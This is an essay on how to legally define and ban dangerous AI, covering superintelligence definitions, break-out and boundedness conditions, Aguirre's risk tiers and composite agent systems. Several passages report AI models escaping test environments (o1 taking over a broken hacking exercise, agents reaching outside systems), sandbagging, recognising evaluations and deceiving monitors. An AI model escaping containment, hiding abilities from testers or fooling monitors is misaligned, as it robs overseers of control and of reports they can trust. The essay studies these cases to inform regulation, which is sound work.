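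If a law exempts AI that lacks a certain ability, a court would need a definition of that ability and evidence about whether a particular AI has it. Existing definitions are hard to apply, and showing that an AI lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one.

### Three wordings of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues first describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A developer could escape that wording if its system were weak at a single task. Article II(2) of their draft treaty avoids this problem by defining superintelligence as AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

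A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI could destroy humanity, which no experiment could safely demonstrate. Experts would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or designing viruses, and the defence would dispute every step of the inference. The two sides would also disagree about which resources to assume the AI has, since an AI on an isolated computer can do far less than the same AI with money and an internet connection. Most of the evidence would exist only after somebody had trained the model.

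The draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who trains beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The prosecutor then only has to prove how many arithmetic steps the training took. Article II(2) states the treaty's purpose, but most cases depend on the computing thresholds. An exemption that relied on the article alone would keep nearly every AI legal, because nobody could prove the charge in time.

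In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It is a few sentences long and was never meant as a statute, but campaigners drafting one would probably start from its wording.

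To prove that a finished AI met this description, a prosecutor would have to compare it with the best human at each of a very large number of tasks. An AI that surpassed everyone at hacking, persuasion and biology but was mediocre at most other work would stay legal. But the statement asks for a ban on development, so a law based on it could also punish the attempt. A prosecutor could then use business plans and letters to investors as evidence, and bring the case before training had finished. This would work against companies that openly say they are building superintelligence, but once the law passed they would presumably stop saying so and describe the same training run as work on better office software.

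An American bill comes closest to a statutory definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
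- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can enable a device or software to potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The second characteristic sets a far lower standard than the statement does, since an AI only has to match humans, and only in most domains. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" weaken the third, so a prosecutor would not need to show that the AI had ever changed itself. The clause about easy modification would stop a developer from evading the bill by selling a model without the scaffold that makes it an agent. But the bill does not specify how much money or skill a modification can take and still count as easy.

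If a ban used this definition, a prosecutor in 2026 could make a serious case against coding agents already on sale. These agents work for hours without help, match people on many tests, and can write software that trains other models. The verdict might depend on which tasks the court included in "most domains or tasks".

No penalty in the bill depends on whether an AI is superintelligent, so nobody would have to prove any of this to enforce it. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for AI trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those who refused, or who released a system without complying, would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A prosecutor would need to prove the size of the training run and the refusal. Officials would use the definition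 of superintelligence to decide what to test for. They would also help Congress judge whether tested systems might become superintelligent, and propose responses up to and including nationalisation.

Drafters should be more careful about borrowing the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case in which an AI behaves contrary to its instructions. This would include a chatbot that answers in English when its operator has told it to use French, so an exemption for AI that could never cause such a scenario would cover hardly any AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead divides loss of control into degrees and reserves the strictest for human extinction.

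### No AI that can break out of its environment

ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" names abilities that appear earlier than superintelligence and are easier to test. One of its conditions forbids AI that can break out of its environment, meaning the computers, networks and permissions its operator intends it to work within. Andrea Miotti explained on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that limits on what an AI may do are useless if it can leave the environment where they apply, just as a jail cell is useless if the prisoner can open the door.

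Miotti's example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in September 2024 with a hacking exercise that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model found a way to control the software running the test, started a new copy of the exercise and got the answer from that. It crossed one boundary but did not leave the server. Miotti acknowledges that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, and wants outside inspectors, not the company, to decide.

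A prosecutor could prove a breach of this condition with one recorded escape, which is far easier than proving that an AI could destroy humanity. The escape might also happen in a test, before the model could do much damage.

But whether an AI meets the condition also depends on the computer it runs on. A simple program can escape a badly configured computer, while even the best model may be unable to leave one with no network connection. A statute would therefore have to specify the test environment. For example, it could have the regulator maintain a standard isolated computer with current security updates and give each model a fixed number of attempts to escape, using the best available tools. Even then, the discovery of a new security flaw could make a legal model illegal without any change to the model.

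Miotti's own version is more flexible. If a company finds that its AI can break out, it must remove the ability or constrain it, and may not keep the AI if it can do neither. If "constrain" includes moving the AI to a more secure computer, the condition applies to the system, and most models could comply. Better isolation would not help if the condition applies to the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and reached outside systems in July 2026. One of the models involved was already on the market, so a condition applied to models might forbid AI that people now use.

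### No unbounded AI

The other condition forbids unbounded AI. Miotti compares a bounded AI to a bridge, whose engineers calculate how many cars it can carry before they build it. A developer would have to state in advance what an AI will and will not be able to do, and give good reasons. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an online essay, describes the goal as limiting an AI in many dimensions at once, so that it is capable enough for the work people want from it but too weak in the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. The essay would also require that people can reliably interrupt the AI, even if it is working against them.

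The developer of a narrow system can often make the case from its design. Miotti gives the example of a neural network that detects cancer in scans. It has learned only from medical images, returns only a short result, and is not connected to anything that runs programs, so its developer can be confident that it will not hack other computers. AlphaFold is much more powerful, but it produces only protein structures. Miotti would accept a very confident estimate for such a system, since complete certainty is rarely possible. The developer can make most of this argument before training, because it depends on the data, the form of the output and the connections to other software.

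The same argument fails for a language model. A model limited to text output can write computer programs, instructions for making poisons and persuasive messages to the staff. Miotti points out that people can still be discovering new abilities in a model a year after its developer tested it.

He would require the developer of a general model to rule out only dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and would let the developer choose the method. He thinks this is possible in principle for general systems short of full superintelligence, but says it "hasn't been done". The available methods are still far from achieving it.

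Mathematicians can prove limits on what a small neural network will do. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, did this for experimental networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. It proved, for instance, that one network would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the computation for such proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A proof also needs an exact description of the outputs it covers. "Turn right" is exact, but nobody has a mathematical description of all the texts that would help someone build a weapon.

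Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, though it gives evidence, not proof, that a model lacks a capability. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had little knowledge of the subject, and 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not easily restore it. But they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, so a model with a search engine could look up some of what was removed. The method also suits factual knowledge better than general skills. A developer can remove papers about viruses, but a model can learn to plan from harmless text about holidays and apply some of that skill to planning an attack.

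The developers of Evo 2 did much the same when they excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The finished model handled the DNA of these viruses poorly. But its weights are public, so anyone with enough skill can train it on the missing sequences. The developers can therefore claim this limit for the model they released, but not for every later version.

Researchers in a field called interpretability also try to infer a model's abilities from its internal calculations. They can find parts of a network that respond to a particular subject or influence a particular behaviour, but they cannot yet produce a complete list of what a large network can do. Setting an upper limit on its abilities would require a nearly complete list.

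A ban on unbounded AI passed today would therefore exempt most narrow systems and forbid most general ones. A test of generality would have nearly the same result, except that under the ban on unbounded AI, a developer who invented a better method of proof could make a general model legal. Developers of small general models would need another argument. The developer of a weak distilled model, for example, might argue that people had used many similar models for years without serious harm. This is reasonable evidence about a familiar kind of AI, but it doesn't apply to a model more capable than any before it.

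### Why tests cannot prove an ability absent

Since design arguments rarely work for general models, a developer would probably offer test results. A test can easily prove that an AI has an ability, because one success is enough. Repeated failure proves much less. Suppose that testers run an agent n times and it never escapes. If p is its true chance of escaping on each run and the runs are independent, the highest value of p that fits the result with 95 percent confidence comes from

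(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without an escape, the agent could still escape once in every 1,000 runs. If customers ran it a million times, it could escape 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Testers who never thought of a particular escape method would learn nothing about it from the 3,000 runs.

A model can also gain abilities after it has been tested. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Most of these raised scores on particular tests more than five times the training computation would have, and some more than twenty times would have. Any further training they required usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run. A regulator who had cleared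 the model without these additions might have to reconsider whenever somebody wrote a better scaffold, and often would not hear about it.

Models that keep learning after release make this worse. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that current safety tests assume training ends before release. If an agent adapts as it works, it may change so much that its original test results no longer apply. A statute could make the exemption expire after a fixed period or a fixed amount of new learning, but the regulator would need enough testers to retest the same products repeatedly.

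A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a group of people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

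A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide its abilities, but an exemption for incapable AI would give its developer a reason to want it to fail. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues found that they could instruct leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering other questions normally. A dishonest company could train a model to do the same, leaving no instruction for an inspector to find.

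Testers can sometimes recover a hidden ability by training the model a little further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that performed a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. A ban should therefore give testers the right to retrain a copy of the model as well as to prompt it. The method is less reliable for abilities that exceed the testers' own, because they may be unable to write a good demonstration.

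In 2026, evaluators had trouble measuring what models could do even on ordinary programming tasks. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, differed widely. Such results can help show a court that a model is capable, but they can't reliably establish the upper limit of its abilities.

### Adding limits on access

Defenders of a capability rule can reply that developers need not rely on tests alone. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. A developer's safety case could combine test results with facts about the system's design and what it can access.

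*Safety Cases* (2024) explains how to build such an argument for advanced AI. The developer specifies the unacceptable outcomes, identifies the events that would have to happen before each one, and argues that those events are unlikely. The developer must also consider harm from several subsystems acting together. A diagram connects the claims to the evidence, and the developer may attach a probability to each claim. One kind of argument is that the AI could not cause the outcome even if it tried. If tests cannot show this, the developer can argue that controls around the AI would stop it.

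Suppose a company estimates that an AI agent trying to leave its isolated computer would succeed 10 percent of the time, and that monitoring software would miss 5 percent of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.5 percent per attempt. But an agent skilled enough to defeat the isolation may be equally good at deceiving the monitor. In the worst case, every attempt the monitor misses succeeds, and the chance is 5 percent, ten times as high. Nuclear engineers can base such figures on decades of records about pumps and valves, but AI developers have few records of escapes, and a new model may behave differently from earlier ones.

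*The Loss of Control Playbook* supports the emphasis on controls. It focuses on outside factors that people can limit today, including the purpose and setting of an AI's use and the resources through which the AI can affect the world. It sets aside the AI's capabilities and inclinations because researchers do not understand well enough how they contribute to loss of control.

This is sensible advice for operating AI, but it means the developer claims only that the AI cannot use a dangerous ability in a particular setting, and no longer that the AI lacks the ability. The exemption would have to cover only that one system, with its isolation and monitoring, and would end when somebody copied the model elsewhere. It could not cover a model with public weights, since nobody controls where people run it. It also could not justify training a model that might escape before the tests were complete,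 so a ban would need another rule for the training run.

### The theorem prover and the coding agent

The two conditions in "A Narrow Path" would apply to the eight test systems roughly as follows.

| System | Could it break out? | Could its developer bound it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | Yes, from its data and outputs |
| Large genome model | No | Yes for escape, but doubtful for dangerous DNA |
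| Self-driving car | Very unlikely with access only to driving controls | Yes, unless it uses a general model |
| Customer-service chatbot | Depends on the model and its tools | Only as a system, through limits on access |
| Coding agent | Possibly | Only as a system, through limits on access |
| Mathematical theorem prover | No, if it learned only formal mathematics | Yes, if its proofs cannot run programs |
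| AlphaEvolve | Unlikely while its test runs are isolated | Doubtful, since it writes and runs new programs |
| Small distilled general model | Probably not | Only by comparison with similar models |

A small prover trained on formal geometry falls outside all three definitions of superintelligence, and its developer can make a good case that it is bounded, because its training data includes nothing about computers or people and a separate program checks its output. The developer must still examine that program closely. A file in the formal language Lean can contain commands that run on the computer while Lean processes it, so a prover that may write any Lean file can, in effect, run software. The developer could close this gap by sending only the proof to a minimal checker on an isolated machine.

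If the prover is a frontier language model, an exemption could cover only the proving service, because the model keeps its other abilities. The company would also have to show that nobody could use the model without the checker.

The coding agent is harder to exempt because the ability that makes it useful is close to the one the ban would forbid. To repair software, an agent has to work out how a program behaves under unexpected conditions. An agent trying to escape an isolated computer does the same with the program that confines it. A developer could leave hacking manuals out of the training data, but the agent might still find security flaws through ordinary debugging skill. Customers also want it to find flaws in their own software so they can fix them.

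If the break-out condition applies to the model, it would therefore tend to forbid the best coding agents and permit mediocre ones. If it applies to the system, a company could still offer a strong agent with restricted permissions, which a bank could accept for repairing its payroll program. But a programmer who wanted to download the agent and run it on a laptop would have to use a weaker one, for which testers could show that even a determined attempt to escape would fail.

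## Combining several criteria in one definition

Each of the six criteria, used alone, forbids some harmless systems or permits some dangerous ones. Drafters can avoid many of these mistakes by combining criteria, so that the ban applies only to AI with several worrying features.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre gives the most detailed version of this approach. He argues that the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that AI lacking at least one of these can be a tool because people keep a means of controlling it. A system without autonomy waits for instructions, however intelligent it is. An autonomous system without generality can do little outside its own field, and people can outwit a system that lacks intelligence.

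An appendix to his essay defines when a system is strong in each property:

- **Autonomy.** The system can perform, "or can easily be made to perform", tasks of many steps or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
- **Generality.** The system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games and video games without being told the rules. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.
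- **Intelligence.** The system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not.

The appendix then sorts AI into five risk tiers, mainly by counting these properties.

| Tier | Which AI | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
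| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
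| RT-4 | Above either of Aguirre's computing caps | Prohibition | Prohibition |

AlphaFold and GPT-4 both belong in RT-1, although AlphaFold is a narrow expert and GPT-4 is a mediocre generalist. MuZero belongs in RT-2, and a self-driving car that drives as well as an expert probably does too. The grading gives companies a reason to leave a property out, because a company that removes autonomy from a general expert system has to register the training run but doesn't need approval for it.

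Only RT-4 is a prohibition. Under RT-3, a developer may build AI that is strong in all three properties if the authorities accept its safety case. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the essay, Aguirre says a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. Nobody can yet supply that for a general model, so RT-3 would work much like a ban until the science improved. A legislature that wanted an outright ban could forbid RT-3 systems, and the comparisons below assume such a ban.

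Some of the definitions would be hard for courts to apply. One gives MuZero as an example of a general system, but MuZero, like AlphaZero, needed a separately trained network for each game. A judge who followed the example would be assessing the training method, while a judge who applied the definition to a single trained network would probably find that network narrow.

The definition of intelligence leaves a larger gap. Aguirre expects that developers under a computing cap might spend half their computation on a general model and the other half on making it superhuman in a few fields. Such a model would not match experts across a broad range of tasks, so its developer could argue that it is weak in intelligence, even if it were superhuman at hacking and persuasion.

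The words "can easily be made to perform" in the definition of autonomy cause the opposite problem. A frontier model in 2026 can work for hours once somebody adds a scaffold, so a model that its developer offers only for answering questions could still count as autonomous. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. Unless one of these methods works, the definition will in practice exempt only AI that is weak or narrow.

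Counting properties also does not measure how much harm a person could do with a system. An expert virology system might be narrow and passive, which would put it in RT-1. Aguirre writes in a note to Keep the Future Human that such a system should probably go in a higher tier.

### Computing caps as a backstop

Aguirre bases his prohibition on computation and his licensing rules on the three properties. He wants the limits of prohibited development to be as precise as possible, but accepts grey areas in the rules for managing powerful AI. Two auditors who examine the same training run should arrive at roughly the same number of operations, while experts will disagree about when an AI becomes general.

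He describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and relies on it only as a "hard backstop". If a developer persuades a regulator that a general model is narrow, the developer is still forbidden to train it beyond the cap. This backstop works only if the caps apply to every model. The appendix describes RT-4 as any model that "also exceeds" a cap, which a lawyer could read as referring only to models already in RT-3. The main text applies the caps to all AI, so a statute should leave out "also".

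As a backstop, Aguirre's training cap would stop only very large models. When he proposed it, the cap was higher than the computation used for any existing model, so a frontier model that a regulator had wrongly classified as narrow would have stayed legal. But a high cap also permits scientific models such as Evo 2, whose training took about 1/440 of the computation that Aguirre would allow. MIRI's lower cap would catch many more misclassified models, but it would also forbid Evo 2. A legislature can set the cap higher if it has more trust in its tests of the three properties.

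### Requiring all three properties or any one

A legislature could forbid AI that is autonomous, general, and expert-level all at once, or AI that has any one of these properties. The second rule would leave little useful AI legal. It would forbid self-driving cars because they are autonomous, small language models because they are general, and AlphaFold because it performs at expert level. The first rule keeps all of these legal, but a developer can get an exemption for a dangerous system by successfully arguing that it lacks one of the three properties.

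Testing errors show how the rules differ. Suppose a regulator tests for each property separately. Each test has a 10 percent chance of missing a property that is present and a 10 percent chance of reporting one that is absent. Assume the errors are independent, so a mistake in one test does not change the chance of a mistake in another.

If the law forbids only AI that tests positive for all three properties, the regulator will catch 72.9 percent (0.9^3) of the systems that have all three and wrongly exempt the other 27.1 percent. If one positive test is enough, the regulator will exempt such a system only when all three tests miss, which happens 0.1 percent of the time (0.1^3). But the any-one rule also wrongly forbids a system with none of the properties 27.1 percent of the time, while the all-three rule does so 0.1 percent of the time.

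The table gives the chance that the regulator forbids a system, and adds a rule that requires two positive tests.

| Properties the system really has | All three tests must be positive | At least two must be positive | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Two | 8.1% | 82.8% | 99.1% |
| One | 0.9% | 17.2% | 91.9% |
| None | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

The two-test rule forbids most systems with exactly two properties, including a self-driving car that drives as well as an expert. It looks like a good compromise only in the top and bottom rows, where its error rate is 2.8 percent.

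In practice, the errors would probably not be independent, because one company prepares the model for all three tests, and a model that recognises tests could deliberately do badly on all of them. If the tests always failed on the same systems, every rule would wrongly exempt 10 percent of the systems that have all three properties. That rate is lower than before for the all-three rule but a hundred times higher for the any-one rule, which is safe only if the tests fail on different systems.

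Developers would also concentrate on the weakest test. Suppose a company raises the chance that the autonomy test misses its system from 10 to 40 percent, while the other tests stay the same and the errors are independent. The chance of a wrong exemption then rises from 27.1 to 51.4 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9) under the all-three rule, and from 0.1 to 0.4 percent under the any-one rule.

A drafter can reduce this weakness in the all-three rule by telling the regulator to treat doubtful results as positive. If this cut each test's miss rate to 2 percent but raised its false alarm rate to 30 percent, the regulator would wrongly exempt 5.9 percent of systems with all three properties and wrongly forbid only 2.7 percent of those with none. It would also wrongly forbid about 29 percent of systems with exactly two (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.3). Makers of self-driving cars would have good reason to object,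 though the legislature could protect them by exempting their products by name.

### The eight test systems compared

The comparison below uses one version of each criterion:

- **Domain** exempts AI for medicine, scientific research or transport.
- **Generality** exempts AI that performs only a narrow range of tasks now.
- **Computation** applies MIRI's cap to new training runs.
- **Autonomy** requires a person to approve each consequential action.
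- **AI research** exempts AI that makes no contribution to AI development.
- **Proven limits** applies ControlAI's conditions on breaking out and on unbounded AI.
- **Combined** forbids AI that is strong in all three of Aguirre's properties.

The chatbot and the coding agent run on a new frontier model, and people approve their consequential actions. AlphaEvolve uses existing language models and tests its programs on an isolated computer. The theorem prover was trained only on formal mathematics. "Unclear" means that the result depends on a disputed word, on a detail that varies between products, or on whether the law applies to the model or the system.

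| System | Domain | Generality | Computation | Autonomy | AI research | Proven limits | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Large genome model | Exempt | Exempt | Forbidden | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt |
| Self-driving car | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt |
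| Customer-service chatbot | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Coding agent | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Exempt | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Mathematical theorem prover | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt |
| AlphaEvolve | Unclear | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Small distilled general model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear | Exempt |

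The combined rule does best on the genome model and the car. A single criterion would forbid each of them, but the combined rule exempts both because they are narrow. It also exempts the small distilled model, which is general but not expert at anything.

Of the two rules that consider autonomy, only the approval rule exempts the coding agent, and only while a programmer approves its commands. Under Aguirre's definition, the agent counts as autonomous because the programmer could easily make it work alone by switching approval off. It is also general, because it uses a frontier model, and expert at programming, so it has all three properties and is not exempt. Under Aguirre's tiers, its developer could still apply to have the agent approved.

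For the chatbot, the result again depends on whether the law judges the parcel company's system or the model underneath.

Whether the combined rule exempts AlphaEvolve depends on how a court measures its generality, which is open to dispute. The system is strong in autonomy and intelligence, since it searches for long periods without help and has improved on the best human results. It accepts problems from any field, but only if a program can score the answers. If its owner convinced a court that this limit makes it narrow, the rule would exempt a system that has already made AI training faster. None of the three properties covers the danger of AI that speeds up AI development. Aguirre writes in a note that it would be wise to forbid AI that can autonomously improve itself, along with AI designed to escape or to copy itself. A statute based on his definition should prohibit these separately.

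### Assembling exempt tools

A developer can also spread the three properties over several components. A model that only answers questions may be general and intelligent, while the short program that carries out its answers is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. If the law applies to each component separately, both could be exempt, although together they have all three properties.

Several narrow AI systems could together do work that none of them could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of AI agents might write a financial report in this way. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Each of the three specialist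 agents would probably count as narrow.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that AGI might first appear as such a "patchwork" of agents that are not individually general. Companies have a financial reason to build one, because the most capable model costs too much for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and exchange work. The patchwork might gain abilities gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces better software for distributing tasks, and people might not notice at first.

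The evidence for this hypothesis about future networks is modest so far. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments by Riedl and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents showed signs of having information about a task's outcome that no member had alone. The groups worked well only if their members shared an objective and made different contributions. These results show that a group can do better than its members, but not that a group of narrow tools can become general.

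### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) presents an assembly of this kind, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, as the safer way to get the benefits of superintelligence. A service is a task that AI performs for people or for other software, such as translating a document. Broad services coordinate narrower ones, much as a chemical company combines the work of chemists, accountants, engineers and salespeople without needing anyone who can do all four jobs.

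Software could represent requests and services as points in the same mathematical space and send each request to the nearest service. If no service was close enough, another service could develop a new one. Eventually the services together could perform almost any task at a superhuman level, although none of them would need to be a general agent.

Drexler thinks this is safer than a single powerful agent for several reasons. A service can know a great deal and still do only one thing. A translation system might use knowledge of chemistry and history, but it finishes when it returns the translated text. Developers can test a stable service thoroughly before release. People can monitor what passes between components without understanding how each one works, and they can use competing services to check one another.

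In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre cites Drexler's model and recommends composite systems for similar reasons. No component would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would be under strict human control. He acknowledges that engineers might find this harder than training one enormous model, but argues that caps on computing would make it the more practical choice.

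Drexler writes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of AI services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", and he expects the services to automate AI research. The complete set would therefore violate ControlAI's limits on general intelligence and on AI that improves AI, even if every service were legal on its own.

The assembly would certainly be general and intelligent, so its legality under Aguirre's rule would depend on its autonomy, the hardest of the three properties to define. If people gave all the orders, the assembly could be a tool. But Drexler warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

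Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agrees with Drexler that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before a single superhuman AI exists. But he argues that Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one agent with its own goals. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety. If developers used weaker services instead, the software coordinating them would have to do more of the planning, which would make that software more like an agent.

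The objection defeats an exemption that covers any assembly of legal parts. It is a weaker criticism of Drexler's claim about safety, because two systems with the same abilities can differ greatly in how easily people can inspect and interrupt them. A ban based only on abilities would forbid both systems, but a rule that also depends on control, such as Aguirre's, could permit the assembly if its developers proved that people would stay in charge.

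### Judging the part, the whole or the operator

A regulator can judge a part of a system before anybody combines it with other software, because the part's developer knows what data and how much computation went into it and can supply this information. For a model with public weights, this may be the only practical time to judge it. But a regulator who judged only parts would probably exempt all the specialists in the financial example and never examine them as a group.

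Judging the whole network of agents would solve that problem if the regulator could identify the network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as generally intelligent. A regulator could track the hardest tasks that networks complete and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data.

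These methods suit an automated company better than an open market. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that superintelligence could arise in either, from centrally coordinated agents or from many separate agents responding to local incentives. In a market, agents from ten companies might work together for a minute and then separate, leaving no lasting system to examine. Aguirre's method of tracing every computation that could affect an output would set a boundary for the system, but in a busy market it might include almost everything.

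Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that sets its own objectives and hires humans for narrow or physical tasks. If a statute exempted every system that includes a human, a company could get such a group exempted by hiring one person for a physical task, such as carrying boxes.

The third possibility is to regulate the operator, the person or company that combines the tools and runs the result. A farmer can buy fertiliser and diesel but in many countries needs a licence to mix them into an explosive. Similarly, a law could let anyone buy exempt tools but forbid them to run a combination that has all three properties. This would suit cases where users write their own scaffolds, because they know what the scaffold does and the model's developer often does not.

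But operators may not realise that their combination has become general, and an open market may not have an operator. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. Aguirre's liability rules partly address this. They make liability "joint and several", so each party responsible for a system can be held liable for all the harm it does, and the parties have to settle their shares among themselves. Suppliers would then have a reason to ask what their customers are building. However, liability applies only after the harm, which is too late for the disasters that supporters of a ban fear most.

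The three approaches work best at different stages. A regulator should judge a model before its developer trains it, and an assembly before anyone runs it. The operator should be responsible for requesting the second judgement. An exemption for one part should not cover the whole assembly. For open markets, the law could adopt a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to confine agents to controlled markets, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Under their proposal, a person would also check the agents' outputs before these affect anything outside the market. The law could then hold the company hosting such a market responsible as its operator.

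## Wording, burden of proof and rules against evasion

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down on their target before completing a full circle. The missiles complied with the treaty because an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth at least once. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, the Soviet Union did not agree to a better-worded ban until 1979. A definition of forbidden AI that combines several criteria gives developers many more words to exploit.

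### Five wordings of one prohibition

Suppose a law forbids AI for unsupervised AI research. A company sells a coding agent, built on a frontier model, to banks, online shops and one AI developer. By default, a programmer approves the agent's commands. Whether the agent is legal depends on the words the law uses to connect the AI to the research.

| The law forbids AI that is ... | What a court examines | Result for the coding agent |
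|---|---|---|
| "designed for" such research | What the developer built it to do | Legal, unless its training aimed at AI research |
| "intended for" such research | What somebody plans to do with it | Legal at the bank, perhaps illegal at the AI developer |
| "capable of" such research | What it can do, whatever anyone wants | Probably illegal everywhere |
| "primarily" designed for such research | Which of its purposes is the main one | Legal, even if AI research was its second purpose |
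| "readily modified to" do such research | How much work the change would take | Probably illegal, because the user can switch approval off |

The phrase "designed for" suits products such as corkscrews, whose makers choose each function, but it suits AI less well because training produces abilities that no engineer specified. A company can truthfully say that it set out to make an agent that programs well and that the agent's skill at AI research was a by-product. A prosecutor would need evidence beyond the skill itself, such as training tasks that rewarded the agent for speeding up the training of other models.

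"Intended for" does not specify whose intention counts. If only the seller's intention matters, the AI developer can buy the agent and use it for any purpose. If the user's intention matters too, the agent can become illegal without any change to the software.

"Capable of" makes intentions irrelevant, but the statute then has to specify the conditions, because an agent that completes a research project once in 1,000 attempts is capable of it in one sense. The phrase has the opposite effect in an exemption. A law that exempted AI "capable of" medical diagnosis would exempt most frontier models, so the drafter would have to write "capable only of".

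The word "primarily" in a ban protects products with many uses. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American law, forbids technology "primarily designed" to break the encryption on copyrighted works. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that Congress had physical "black boxes" in mind, but pirates used free software, and courts applied the ban to the programs and even to links to them. "Primarily" didn't help the defendants, because their programs did little besides break encryption, but it would help the maker of a coding agent, which has thousands of other uses.

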